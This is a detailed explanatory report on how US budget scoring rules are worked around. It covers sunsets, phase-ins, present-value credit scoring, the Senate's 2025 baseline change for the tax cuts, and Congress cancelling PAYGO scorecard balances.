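A final-year test does not require distant forecasts. Under this proposal, which the committee describes as a stricter alternative to current PAYGO rules, no bill could increase the deficit in the tenth year of the window. The phased-in tax cut costs $10 billion that year, so its sponsors would have to find $10 billion in savings for the same year. Phasing in the cut slowly would reduce that requirement only if the cut was still growing after year ten.

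The committee's milder proposal is to require offsets over years six to ten as a group. For the phased-in tax cut, this means $40 billion of savings in those years. A 2014 House bill that used temporary savings to pay for a permanent replacement of Medicare's payment formula would have failed this test. The bill included a five-year delay of the requirement to buy health insurance, which saved $159 billion, more than the $138 billion cost of the new payments. But the savings came mainly in the first five years, and the bill had a large net cost in the next five.

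CLASS would pass either version, since in 2019 it still brought in $6.8 billion more than it cost. A tax cut that began in year eleven would also pass, though the Byrd rule could stop it in a reconciliation bill. Sponsors could also end a policy in year nine and expect a later Congress to renew it.

A one-year test also makes timing shifts more valuable. The 2015 budget deal moved pension premiums and Medicare cuts into the tenth year of its window, the year a final-year test would count. If Congress adopted the test without a better rule on timing shifts, a sponsor could offset the last year of a permanent tax cut by collecting a fee a few weeks early. The five-year version is less vulnerable because a one-time shift offsets a smaller share of the total.

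### Recording a loan's whole cost at the start

For loans, Congress went further and stopped relying on the window. Sastry and Sheiner (2015), in *Credit Scoring and Scoring of Risk*, explain that the old method counted cash as it moved, so a 20-year student loan looked very expensive. The government paid out the money at once and got much of it back after the window closed. If a bank made the loan and the government guaranteed it, the score showed only the cost of the guarantee. Lawmakers therefore had a reason to choose guarantees even when the two arrangements were economically identical.

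Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, scorekeepers record the expected lifetime cost of a loan or guarantee when the government makes it. They estimate all future payments, allow for defaults, and convert the result to present value, which is what a future sum is worth today. At a discount rate of r, a payment of P dollars due in t years has a present value of P / (1 + r)ᵗ. The act sets r at the interest rate on Treasury securities that last about as long as the loan.

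Suppose the government lends $100 million and expects, after allowing for defaults, a single repayment of $190 million in 20 years. A ten-year cash score shows a cost of $100 million. At a Treasury rate of 3 percent, the repayment has a present value of $105 million, so the loan shows a gain of $5 million under the act. Sponsors can no longer improve the score by moving the repayment date across the edge of the window.

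But the discount rate now has a large effect. Private investors would want extra interest for the risk that defaults turn out worse than expected, especially in a recession, when money is scarce. At 4 percent, the same repayment is worth $87 million today, and the loan shows a loss of $13 million. Including this extra interest in the discount rate is called fair-value scoring, and it can turn an apparent profit into a cost for whole programs. For student loans made from 2015 to 2024, CBO estimated a gain of $135 billion under the act and a loss of $88 billion at fair value.

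CBO prefers fair value but must use the act's method for official scores, so it publishes both estimates for some programs. OMB prefers the act's method. The House passed bills in 2012 and 2014 to require fair value, but the Senate passed neither.

Supporters of fair value such as Jason Delisle and Jason Richwine, quoted by Sastry and Sheiner, argue that a loophole in the act would let the government buy almost any private asset at its market price and claim an immediate profit. In the example above, it could pay $87 million for the right to the repayment and record it as worth $105 million, even though only the asset's owner had changed.

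Opponents reply that the government bears risk more cheaply than private investors because it can borrow during a recession and spread the losses over many years. They also object to adding a charge for risk only to loans, which OMB says would put "a thumb on the scale against credit assistance." Spending on unemployment benefits, for example, rises in every recession, but the scores for those benefits include no such charge.

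The objection about consistency is strong, but it does not close the loophole. A lower cost of bearing risk may justify some gain on a loan, but it doesn't justify a Treasury rate, which implies that the cost is zero. The economist Donald Marron raises a separate problem he calls the "magic-money-machine." Even if the lifetime profit is real, the act records all of it at the start, so lawmakers can spend it years before the borrowers repay. He would spread the profit over the life of the loan.

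Present-value scoring could also work outside lending, for example for retirement accounts. In a traditional account, savers deduct contributions from taxable income and pay tax when they withdraw the money. In a Roth account, they pay tax first and withdraw the money tax-free. Auerbach (2008), in *Federal Budget Rules*, notes that the two are equivalent if tax rates stay constant, but that moving money into Roth accounts brings tax payments forward. When Congress made such moves easier in 2006, the official estimate showed a gain of $6.4 billion in the first decade. The Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center expected losses of more than $12 billion in the second decade and $30 billion in the third, and a net loss in present value over 40 years.

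In the running example, the method removes most of the reward for a phase-in. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a permanent $10 billion-a-year tax cut that starts in full has a present value of $333 billion. Phasing it in lowers that by 12 percent, to $293 billion, whereas it lowers the ten-year score by 45 percent. But raising the discount rate to 5 percent lowers the present value of the tax cut that starts in full to $200 billion. If Congress could choose the rate for each bill, sponsors would gain more by arguing for a higher rate than by delaying the tax cut.

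## Sunsets on policies meant to last

A sunset is a date written into a law on which one of its provisions expires. It removes a policy's cost from the later years of the window, whereas a phase-in lowers the cost in the early years. If the $10 billion-a-year tax cut ends after five years, its score is $50 billion instead of $100 billion. A later Congress can renew the cut, but the cost of the renewal is then counted in a different bill's score.

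Sponsors can also use the expiry date to make the annual cut bigger. Under a limit of $100 billion over ten years, they can enact a permanent cut of $10 billion a year or a five-year cut of $20 billion a year. If Congress renews the larger cut for the other five years, it costs $200 billion in total, twice the limit.

### Why budget rules encourage expiry dates

The law professor Rachelle Holmes Perkins explains in *Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic* (2014) that scorekeepers take each bill as written, so they stop counting a tax break's cost at its expiry date even if Congress has renewed it for decades. Her main example is the tax credit for business research, which Congress created as a temporary measure in 1981. A two-year renewal cost $15 billion, while making the credit permanent would have cost nearly $100 billion over ten years. A short renewal is also easier to pay for, because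 sponsors can count ten years of new revenue against one or two years of cost. For example, a fee that raises $1 billion a year for ten years covers a $10 billion tax cut that lasts one year.

The Byrd rule adds to the incentive because sponsors of a reconciliation bill can satisfy it by setting an expiry date instead of offsetting the cost. The rule is meant to protect later years from new deficits, but the expiry dates leave a later Congress to choose between letting taxes rise and adding to deficits. Perkins notes that the Senate's $5 billion limit on deficits in later decades gives sponsors of ordinary bills the same reason to make tax breaks temporary.

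Neither rule forces Congress to use a sunset. In *Sunsets in the Tax Code*, the economists Gale and Orszag (2003) quote Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison, who explained that the 2003 tax cut needed sunsets to fit "an artificial constraint of $350 billion." They call such claims disingenuous. Congressional leaders could have sought 60 votes to waive the Byrd rule, or brought up an ordinary bill, to which the $350 billion limit would not have applied. The leaders chose reconciliation because they had only a slim majority.

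### The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003

Before 2001, Congress mostly used sunsets for small tax breaks. The 2001 tax law, scored at about $1.35 trillion, was the first big tax law set to expire as a whole, at the end of 2010. The Byrd rule would have let the cuts run until the window closed in September 2011. According to Gale and Orszag, Congress chose the earlier date partly to fit more tax cuts under its limit. By their figures, continuing the expiring provisions would have cost $131 billion in fiscal 2011, a rough indication of how much room Congress gained. By 2013 the yearly cost would have been $240 billion.

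The House Policy Committee (2002), a Republican body that wanted to make the cuts permanent, met with business owners, taxpayers' representatives, and tax and budget experts. None of them could find a logical policy reason for making the law temporary.

Congress set even shorter deadlines in 2003. It scheduled several tax breaks for families and businesses to expire after 2004 or 2005, and lower tax rates on dividends and capital gains to expire after 2008. The official cost was $350 billion, but Gale and Orszag estimated that it would reach $1.09 trillion through 2013 if Congress extended everything. Just after the House passed the bill, Speaker Dennis Hastert said "it could end up being a trillion-dollar bill, because this stuff is extendable."

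In December 2010, Congress renewed the main income tax cuts for two years. In January 2013 it made most of them permanent, but let the top rate rise again for the highest earners. Sponsors did not have to offset the cuts they kept because, as Perkins notes, the 2010 PAYGO law had already exempted most of their cost.

### The 2017 tax law

Republicans passed the 2017 tax law through reconciliation, and the Joint Committee on Taxation put its cost at about $1.5 trillion over ten years. They made the corporate rate cut permanent but set most of the individual cuts to expire at the end of 2025. Gale, Page and colleagues (2026), in *One Big Beautiful Bill?*, call the expiration a deliberate design choice that did not necessarily mean lawmakers wanted the cuts to end.

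Some of the business provisions were scheduled to become less generous in stages rather than expire on a single date. Companies could deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, but this break was to shrink after 2022 and disappear by 2027. From 2022 they also had to spread research deductions over five years. These scheduled tax increases lowered the score just as a sunset does, and Congress reversed the main ones in 2025 at a cost of $772 billion.

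In 2024, CBO estimated that making the 2017 law's temporary provisions permanent would reduce revenue by almost $4 trillion over ten years and, with interest, add more than $4.5 trillion to deficits. Renewal was thus projected to cost more than twice as much as the whole law was in 2017, though the comparison is inexact because the original score covers a different decade and includes offsetting tax increases.

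Congress was under strong pressure to extend the individual tax cuts. Muresianu and Cluggish calculate in *One Big Beautiful Bill Does Better with Permanence* that taxes would have gone up for 62 percent of taxpayers if the cuts had expired. Gale and colleagues describe how the debate moved quickly from whether to increase deficits to how much. In July 2025, Congress made the individual cuts permanent, and the Senate changed the baseline so that the extension counted as free.

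### Build Back Better

Democrats used the same method in 2021 for the Build Back Better bill, President Biden's plan for child care, health care and family benefits. According to CBO's *Budgetary Effects of Making Specified Policies in the Build Back Better Act* (2021), the House-passed version would have added $0.2 trillion to deficits over ten years, or $3.0 trillion if its main temporary policies were made permanent. Both totals include interest and the expected gains from stricter tax enforcement.

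| Policy | Ends after | Cost as written | Cost if permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger child tax credit | 2022 | $185 billion | $1,597 billion |
| Child care and preschool | 2027 | $381 billion | $752 billion |
| Health insurance subsidies | 2025 or 2026 | $74 billion | $220 billion |
| Larger earned income tax credit | 2022 | $13 billion | $135 billion |

CBO counted the child care and preschool spending programs only through 2027, although scorekeepers in principle assume that any spending program costing more than $50 million a year will continue past its expiry date. Perkins concluded in 2014 that sponsors therefore gained nothing by making such a program temporary, but the rule was a weaker safeguard against that tactic in practice.

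The child tax credit accounted for more than half of the difference between the two versions. Its permanent cost was high partly because of another sunset. Under the 2017 law, the existing credit was due to fall from $2,000 to $1,000 per child after 2025, so keeping it at $3,000 would have required a bigger increase from then on.

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) instead assumed that Congress would extend at least part of the 2017 law. As CRFB's *CBO Estimates a Permanent Build Back Better* explains, this made the permanent credit about $400 billion cheaper but a larger deduction for state and local taxes about $350 billion more expensive. The totals before interest were close, at $2.81 trillion for CRFB and $2.75 trillion for CBO, partly because the largest differences happened to cancel out.

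Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote Democrats needed, objected to the expiry dates. If the sponsors wanted the programs to last ten years, he asked, "then what's the real cost?" *Without Budget Gimmicks, Biden's 'Build Back Better' Will Add $3 Trillion* (Boehm, 2021) quotes him, along with a response from CRFB's president, Maya MacGuineas. She credited Biden with promising to pay for any extensions, but said that Congress had more often borrowed the money.

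Manchin came out against the bill later that month, and it never passed the Senate. The larger child credit had been in force for 2021 under an earlier law, and it expired at the end of that year. In 2022 Congress extended the health insurance subsidies through 2025, but they had lapsed by February 2026, when CRFB (2026) estimated the cost of reviving them. The $3.0 trillion estimate was therefore a poor forecast of what Congress would do, though it fairly measured what the sponsors wanted.

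### The 2025 reconciliation act

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2025 act would add $3.4 trillion to deficits through 2034, or $4.1 trillion with interest. Although the act made the 2017 tax cuts permanent, it created new temporary ones. Deductions for tips, overtime pay, car loan interest and older taxpayers end after 2028, and a higher limit on the deduction for state and local taxes ends after 2029.

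Congress had to choose between a larger child tax credit and a longer-lasting one. Muresianu and Cluggish show that the House would have raised the credit to $2,500 per child, but only through 2028, while the final law set it permanently at $2,200.

Making ten of the temporary tax provisions permanent would bring the act's total cost to about $5 trillion, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. It would also raise the act's effect on the 2034 deficit from $397 billion to $589 billion. The expiry dates keep that $192 billion difference out of the tenth year, which would have made the act look much better under a final-year test.

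The estimate in CRFB's *What's In the One Big Beautiful Bill Act?* (2025) is higher, at $5.5 trillion, because it also assumes that Congress will continue temporary spending on defense, immigration enforcement and other programs. That spending adds about $500 billion, and interest accounts for the other $50 billion or so of the gap. CBO's narrower figure leaves out some costs that are likely to recur, such as the pay of newly hired immigration officers, while CRFB's may include purchases of military equipment that Congress need not repeat. In 2026, CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* raised the estimate that assumes permanence to more than $5.6 trillion through 2034, or nearly $6.5 trillion through 2035.

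### How often Congress renews temporary tax breaks

The best records of renewal cover "tax extenders," a group of mostly small tax breaks that Congress enacts for a year or two at a time. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) lists the provisions that expire and tracks what Congress does about them. These are simple counts, and the results for three rounds are:

- **Expired at the end of 2013:** Congress renewed most but not all of more than 50 provisions, as Sherlock (2015) reports in *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2014 (“Tax Extenders”)*.
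- **Expired at the end of 2014:** Congress renewed all 52, according to CRS's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2016 (“Tax Extenders”)*. It made some permanent, extended several through 2019 and gave many others two years.
- **Expired at the end of 2017:** There were 28 of these, by the count in CRS's *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2017 (“Tax Extenders”)*. A 2019 law dealt with nearly all of them, as Sherlock (2020) notes in *Tax Provisions Expiring in 2020 (“Tax Extenders”)*.

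The research credit was among those that became permanent in 2015. Congress had renewed it 16 times by then, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders?*

These counts probably overstate how often Congress renews temporary policies in general. Congress had already renewed many of the provisions in earlier rounds, and any it had dropped were no longer on the list. The counts also give a minor tax break the same weight as the research credit. They are good evidence that an established tax break will survive its expiry date, but much weaker evidence about a new and expensive benefit such as the larger child credit.

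Renewal does not prove that the sponsors were disguising the cost, either. Congress may try out a tax break, find that it works and keep it. But Mazur (2019), in *Temporary Tax Policy in the United States*, told a House subcommittee that Congress may keep tax breaks that don't work if it routinely renews them without rigorous evaluation. He also criticized Congress for renewing lapsed breaks retroactively. A company cannot change how much research it did last year, so a retroactive renewal mostly rewards it for what it had already done.

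### The case for and against sunsets

The dispute over sunsets depends largely on what Congress would have done without them. Gale and Orszag accept that sunsets suit some policies. A temporary tax break for investment, for example, can work better in a recession than a permanent one, because companies hurry to invest before it ends. They also accept that an expiry date on a tax cut of a given size gives a later Congress more freedom. But they object that recent sponsors used sunsets to make the yearly cut larger, and that ending a tax cut people already have is harder than never starting it.

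In the running example, the permanent cut of $10 billion a year costs $300 billion over 30 years. The five-year cut of $20 billion a year costs $100 billion if it ends on time and $600 billion if Congress keeps renewing it without offsets. If p is the chance that Congress keeps renewing it, its expected cost is 100 + 500p billion dollars, which is less than $300 billion only if p is below 40 percent. However, the five-year cut can't cost more than a permanent cut of $20 billion a year.

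George Yin, chief of staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation from 2003 to 2005, defends temporary laws. In *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint* (2009), he challenges the view that permanent laws preserve fiscal discipline. In a shorter piece, *Temporary Laws, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint*, he uses the research credit as his example. Because the credit kept expiring, Congress had to account for its cost in each of its more than 25 years. If Congress had made the credit permanent in 1981, its cost after the first budget window would not have counted against any budget limit.

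This can work even when Congress is slow to pay. Suppose Congress renews the $10 billion tax cut every year and each time adds a new $1 billion-a-year fee that lasts ten years. It will have borrowed $45 billion by the tenth year, but from then on the fees will bring in $10 billion a year and cover the cut in full. If Congress had instead made the cut permanent and offset only its first ten years, nothing would offset the $10 billion cost in year eleven.

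The law professor Rebecca Kysar disputes that Congress behaves this way. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), she argues that temporary laws lack the benefits their defenders claim and harm the political process. Legislators can escape the restraint under political pressure, and people and businesses struggle to plan around laws that may lapse. She recommends a presumption against temporary laws in most cases.

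Sunsets also give interest groups a reason to keep lobbying. A columnist at the Tax Policy Center remembers meeting a miserable-looking lobbyist in September 1986, after Congress had finished work on a tax bill. The bill permanently gave the lobbyist's client everything it wanted, so the client no longer needed him.

The history of the extenders supports Yin for the 1990s and Kysar for the years after 2000. Mazur recalls that under the PAYGO rules of the 1990s, members who wanted to extend a tax break had to find offsets, so they had to weigh its benefits against the cost to someone else, as Yin's argument requires. After 2000, Congress generally renewed the breaks without offsets. The Peterson Foundation's *Tax Extenders* reports that on the night Congress passed the 2017 tax law, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee filed another bill, without offsets, to extend expired and expiring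 tax breaks, including those for horse racing and motorsports.

The large tax cuts fit the critics' account better. The sponsors of the 2001 and 2003 laws used sunsets to keep bigger cuts under a budget limit, and Congress later kept most of those cuts without paying for them. In 2025, with the 2017 cuts about to expire, lawmakers had to consider the cost again, as Yin would want, and CBO published it before the final votes. The expiry date made them accountable for a second decision but did little to restrain them, and they extended the cuts.

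The top tax rate in 2013, the larger child credit and the health insurance subsidies support Yin's side. In each case a costly policy ended on schedule, at least in part, because supporters could not win another vote. If those policies had been permanent, opponents would have had to pass a repeal. On this record, sunsets preserve a real choice when a policy's support is narrow or has faded, but they have done little to restrain tax cuts that most taxpayers receive.

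### Scoring renewal in advance

Gale and Orszag wanted every major CBO budget analysis to include a projection that assumed temporary tax provisions would continue. CBO now makes similar estimates for some bills when members ask, often members who oppose the bill. Fox and Raju report in *CBO issues score on how much Build Back Better would cost* that Republicans requested the 2021 estimate to make the bill look more expensive. Zaretsky reports in *New Tax Law, New Consequences* that Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, requested the estimate for the 2025 act. CBO published it a month after the president signed the act. Publishing such estimates automatically before a vote would make them timely and less partisan.

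Even then, the estimates would only inform members, because no budget limit depends on them. The 2021 estimate may have helped defeat Build Back Better, but Manchin had complained about the expiry dates before CBO published it. These estimates also depend on which policies someone chooses to extend and whether Congress pays for the extensions. In 2021, CBO assumed no new offsets, although Biden had promised them.

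Perkins proposes the stronger remedy of changing the official score. Scorekeepers would presume that a tax break lasts for the whole window even if the law sets an earlier expiry date. The five-year version of the $10-billion-a-year tax cut would then be scored at $100 billion. If the sponsors overcame the presumption, the cut would be scored at $50 billion, but they could offset it only with savings from those same five years, not with ten years of small fees.

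The presumption needs an exception for policies that really are temporary, such as tax relief after a hurricane, but it is hard to decide who should grant it. If sponsors only had to declare a policy temporary, they could just insert the required words, as drafters did under the 1987 rule on timing shifts. The declaration would be more credible if it also committed Congress to offset the full cost of any renewal, though a later Congress could waive that requirement. Alan Auerbach instead argues that a better-designed budget window would remove the incentive to use sunsets.

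Any such presumption also has to match the baseline. If scorekeepers count the cost of a tax cut through year ten, they can reasonably treat a renewal in year six as free, because they have already counted its cost. But if they count only the first five years and then assume in the baseline that the cut continues, no score ever includes the cost of years six to ten.

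## Changed baselines and cancelled penalties

Timing shifts, phase-ins and sunsets are design-arounds, meaning they change a bill's policies or dates so that it scores better under the existing rules. A congressional majority can also leave the bill as it is and either change the baseline used to score it or accept a bad score and cancel the penalty. In the summer of 2025 the Senate changed the baseline for a tax bill, and four months after the bill became law Congress cancelled the automatic cuts it would have triggered. Both steps were possible because Congress controls its own budget procedures, much as AI developers can revise the safety frameworks they write for themselves.

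### Two baselines for one tax cut

A current-law baseline assumes that a temporary tax cut will end on its expiry date, while a current-policy baseline assumes that it will continue. Suppose Congress enacted the $10 billion-a-year tax cut for five years, it is about to expire, and a new bill would make it permanent. The new bill's score covers the next ten years.

| Next ten years | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline |
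|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cut already in the baseline | $0 | $100 billion |
| Cost of the cut if the bill passes | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Score of the bill | $100 billion | $0 |

Taxpayers get the same money and the government borrows the same amount under either baseline. But a current-policy baseline can turn a cost into a saving. According to Roll Call's *‘Current policy’ debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts*, the January 2013 law that kept most of the Bush tax cuts cost nearly $4 trillion on a current-law baseline. The Obama White House said the law cut deficits by more than $600 billion, because it compared the law with a future in which all the tax cuts continued, including those for the highest earners.

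CBO's official baseline mostly follows current law. Brookings' *How low can you go?* explains that CBO must assume that tax cuts expire on schedule, but that annual appropriations continue after they run out and grow with inflation. Republicans could therefore fairly say that the official method already treats some temporary policies as lasting.

### How the Senate changed its baseline

Republicans wanted to use reconciliation to make the expiring 2017 tax cuts permanent. On a current-law baseline, permanent cuts without offsets would break the Byrd rule. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53.

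In April 2025 the Senate adopted a budget resolution by 51 votes to 48 (Foundation for American Innovation, *Parliamentarians Advise, Senators Decide*, 2025). The resolution allowed Lindsey Graham, chair of the Senate Budget Committee, to write the continuation of the 2017 tax cuts into the baseline. According to Roll Call, this reduced the revenue loss on paper from $3.7 trillion to zero. The Finance Committee could then add up to $1.5 trillion of further tax cuts, and only those would be subject to the Byrd rule.

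Graham also relied on section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, under which the Senate uses its Budget Committee's estimates to enforce budget rules. Senators often disagree about what a provision would cost, and this power gives the presiding officer one figure to use when ruling on an objection. The Congressional Research Service confirms that presiding officers rely on the committee's chair for that figure. Republicans also cited a 2022 staff report, written when Bernie Sanders was chair, which said that the chair "makes the call on questions of numbers." But choosing the baseline was not obviously a question of numbers rather than of rules.

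Questions about the rules normally go to the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser who hears both parties in private and says whether she thinks a provision breaks the Byrd rule. Presiding officers traditionally follow her advice, but it isn't binding. Democrats asked to meet with her about the baseline, but Republicans "flat-out refused," according to a person familiar with the talks cited in The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling*. A committee spokesperson told reporters that section 312 made a meeting unnecessary (Deseret News, 2025). Graham said the parliamentarian had agreed that the baseline was his to set, while Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee said she had not resolved the question.

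The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated on June 28 that the bill would reduce deficits by $508 billion through 2034 against the Senate's baseline, which assumed that 26 provisions of the 2017 law would continue. A day later, it estimated that the bill would increase deficits by nearly $3.3 trillion against the usual baseline, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025). Nearly all of the difference was in revenue, which the bill would reduce by $4.5 trillion against the usual baseline but by only $829 billion against the Senate's.

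Jeff Merkley, the Budget Committee's senior Democrat, asked CBO about the part of the bill that came from the Finance Committee. CBO replied in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) that this part would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits by 2034 and more in later years. In the footnotes, CBO estimated that under the Senate's baseline the same part would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion and would not increase them after 2034. Whether the bill broke the Byrd rule therefore depended on the baseline.

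When the bill reached the floor, the majority leader, John Thune, raised a Byrd rule objection to his own party's text so that the presiding officer could reject the objection. The presiding officer did so, stating that he "must rely on determinations made by the Budget Committee" (Congressional Record, 2025). Merkley appealed and lost by 53 votes to 47, according to The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies*. This procedure shifted the 60-vote requirement from Republicans, who would have needed 60 votes to waive the rule, to Democrats, who needed 60 to overturn the ruling.

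President Trump signed the act on July 4. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that, against its usual baseline, the act would cost $3.4 trillion through 2034 and raise deficits after that too. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* reports that it would save $366 billion against a current-policy baseline.

A final-year test would not have helped, because the June bill reduced the 2034 deficit by $224 billion when measured against the Senate's baseline. The enacted law raised that year's deficit by $268 billion, before interest, when measured against CBO's baseline.

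### The supporters' case

Supporters argued that keeping tax rates where they are is not a new policy. The White House's *MEMO* (2025) said that in "no political universe" would Republicans in Congress let the 2017 cuts lapse, and that CBO's conventions failed to account for this. The prediction was reasonable, given what Congress had done with the Bush tax cuts.

The other argument concerned the sunset cycle. In *How Trump's "Big, Beautiful Bill" Ends Decades of Temporary Tax Policy Games*, Brashers (2025), writing for the Heritage Foundation, compares repeated short extensions to renting by the month and celebrating the money saved by not paying for a year. He estimates that the act settled 90 percent of the unresolved parts of the tax code, and he thinks making the 2017 cuts permanent also brings hidden deficits into the open. He has a point, because CBO's earlier baselines showed revenue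 recovering after 2025, while its future ones will include the cost of those cuts in every year.

Republicans could also point to precedents. Budget offices under Presidents Bush and Obama published baselines that assumed the Bush tax cuts would continue. In 2021, Democrats used a budget resolution to tell CBO to assume continued funding for Head Start, a preschool program, which lowered the estimated cost of their own reconciliation bill by about $19 billion. The House passed that bill, but the Senate never took up the provision. The Head Start instruction was the closest precedent, though the amount was only about half a percent of the $3.7 trillion at stake in 2025.

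These arguments support using a current-policy baseline for forecasting, but baselines have other uses. Someone projecting the national debt in 2034 should assume that popular tax cuts will survive. A senator deciding whether to extend them needs to know what the extension would cost compared with letting the bill fail, which in 2025 would have meant higher taxes.

The arguments for making the tax cuts permanent also don't justify scoring a permanent extension at zero. Republicans could have made the cuts permanent under a current-law baseline by offsetting their cost in the later years or winning 60 votes in the Senate.

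### The critics' case

Merkley called the baseline "phony" and said no one had ever used this power in reconciliation. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, called the move the "nuclear option," the Senate's term for overriding its own rules by a simple majority. Ritz and Kilander (2025), in *Congressional Republicans Take Dangerous Step Towards Ending Budget Enforcement*, objected that a $4.6 trillion addition to the national debt would appear free.

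Some Republicans were uneasy too. Jodey Arrington, who chaired the House Budget Committee, said the Senate's plan set "a dangerous precedent." Senator Bill Cassidy voted for it but warned his colleagues about opening Pandora's box, even if the rules allowed them to.

In *A Better Byrd Rule*, written for the conservative Manhattan Institute, VerBruggen concludes that Republicans violated no written rule but abandoned standard practice. The Byrd rule doesn't specify which baseline to use, or even how long the budget window may be. Senators had followed the same practice for decades without writing it down.

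Brookings objects, more practically, that someone has to choose which expiring policies to treat as permanent. Graham's adjustment covered the 2017 tax cuts, and Wyden established on the floor that the rest of the Finance Committee's text stayed on the current-law baseline. The score therefore treated the 2017 tax cuts as already permanent but assumed that the new deductions for tips and overtime would end after 2028. A consistent current-policy score would have assumed that the new deductions continued too.

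### Costs that no score counts

Either method works if scorekeepers use it consistently. On a current-law baseline, the five-year tax cut is scored at $50 billion when Congress enacts it and another $100 billion when Congress makes it permanent, so the two scores cover all 15 years. But if scorekeepers count the expiry date when scoring the first bill and ignore it when scoring the second, the scores add up to $50 billion however long the cut lasts.

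Sponsors could take this much further. Under a limit of $100 billion, they could enact a one-year tax cut of $100 billion and make it permanent the next year at a score of zero. The tax cut would cost $1 trillion over ten years. With an ordinary sunset, they would at least have to account for the cost again at renewal.

This is broadly what happened to the 2017 individual tax cuts. The original score counted their cost only through the end of 2025, and the Senate then scored extending them as costing nothing. If Congress had made them permanent in a single reconciliation bill in 2017 without further offsets, the bill would have broken the Byrd rule. Congress instead made them permanent through two bills eight years apart, and the Senate treated both as complying with the rule.

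CBO had published the cost, but it did not count against the Senate's limits. VerBruggen expects future majorities of either party to use the method to extend other temporary policies indefinitely. The deductions for tips and overtime will be an early test.

### How Congress cancels PAYGO penalties

The 2010 PAYGO law still counted the cost of extending the tax cuts, because it specifies its own baseline, which Graham's adjustment didn't change. The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* criticizes that baseline and lists the tax act as saving $1.4 trillion, which it calls the "true budgetary impact." But its scorecards include the full cost of the extension, as the law requires.

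The scorecard averages also include the current year's effects, so the five-year total for 2025 covered fiscal 2025 through 2030. It was $2,646 billion, or $529 billion a year, and the ten-year total was $4,440 billion, or $444 billion a year. If both scorecards show a net cost, the president must cut spending by the larger annual amount. Because the scorecards enter the average in every year, a law that phases in can trigger cuts before most of its cost is incurred, and one that expires in year three still counts in later years.

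In August, the Congressional Budget Office's *CBO’s Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) used a slightly shorter period and put the automatic cuts required in fiscal 2026 at $415 billion. The law limits cuts to Medicare to 4 percent, or about $45 billion, and exempts Social Security and many programs for poor people. Everything else that the president could cut came to roughly $120 billion. If OMB had cancelled all of it and made the full Medicare cut, the total would have been only about two-fifths of the required amount.

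In November 2025, Congress cancelled the spending cuts that the PAYGO scorecards would have required. A clause in a government funding law stated that the scorecards' balances "shall be zero." OMB subtracted $529 billion from each year of one scorecard and $444 billion from each year of the other, and reported that no cuts were necessary.

The Congressional Research Service published a full count of such exemptions in September 2026. From 2010 to 2025, Congress enacted 82 measures whose effects it kept off the scorecards wholly or in part, and five laws that erased existing balances. The amounts removed from the ten-year scorecard were:

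| Reason | Amount |
|---|---|
| Exceptions in the 2010 law, mainly for emergencies | $2.40 trillion |
| Exclusions that Congress wrote into later laws | $7.83 trillion |
| Erased balances | $6.85 trillion |
| Total | $17.07 trillion |

No president has ever had to order the cuts.

If Congress had enforced the rule, it would have written some of those laws differently or not passed them, so the $17.07 trillion doesn't measure how much borrowing enforcement would have prevented. About $1.5 trillion of it was for emergencies in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when most economists would want a deficit rule waived. One exception made the rule stricter. The 2010 law denied credit for the projected savings from CLASS, the long-term care program, which kept $78.6 billion of doubtful savings off the ten-year scorecard.

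But Congress made most of the exemptions after it adopted the rule, often for the laws the rule was supposed to restrain. The largest, $3.9 trillion, was for the January 2013 law on the Bush tax cuts. Perkins attributes the lack of offsets for those cuts to an exemption in the 2010 law, but according to the Congressional Research Service, that exemption covered only laws enacted by the end of 2011, and the 2013 law included a new one. The second largest, $1.5 trillion, was for the 2017 tax law, and Congress put that exemption in a separate bill.

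Erasing balances has become more important as the sums have grown. The first three laws that erased balances, from 2018 to 2020, involved small sums, and the 2018 law erased a $55 billion credit. The last two, in December 2024 and November 2025, removed $2.4 trillion and $4.4 trillion.

### Whether the rules restrained deficits

The best evidence that budget rules can work, despite this record, comes from the 1990s, when Congress had caps on annual appropriations and the first PAYGO rules. Auerbach compared lawmaking under successive sets of rules. For 1984 to 2007, he used CBO's forecast revisions, which separate the effects of new laws from those of the economy.

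Under the 1990s rules, new laws had almost no net effect on deficits. After those rules collapsed around 1999, the laws passed in an average half-year widened the deficit by about 0.33 percent of potential GDP, which is what the economy could produce at full employment. But economic and budget conditions also changed, and when Auerbach adjusted for them, the later figure fell to about 0.07 percent. He calls any conclusion about deficit control "highly tentative."

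Auerbach is more confident that the rules changed what legislators did, because the changes matched the design of each rule. Under the one-year deficit targets of the late 1980s, Congress concentrated its savings in the year it passed them. By one estimate he cites, half of that period's deficit reduction came from one-time savings such as asset sales. Under the 1990 rules, which counted several years, Congress put its savings later, and the new laws slightly raised deficits in the year they were enacted. This is good evidence that legislators respond to the period a rule covers, but weaker evidence on whether they borrow less in total.

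Auerbach offers an explanation for how a rule can have an effect even when the majority that adopted it can repeal it. Suppose every legislator wants low deficits but also wants money for a favorite program. Without a limit, each one asks for the money, since holding back would only leave more for the others. With an overall limit, they have to compete for the same money, and all of them may prefer the result. They then have a reason to keep the rule as long as it requires roughly what most of them want.

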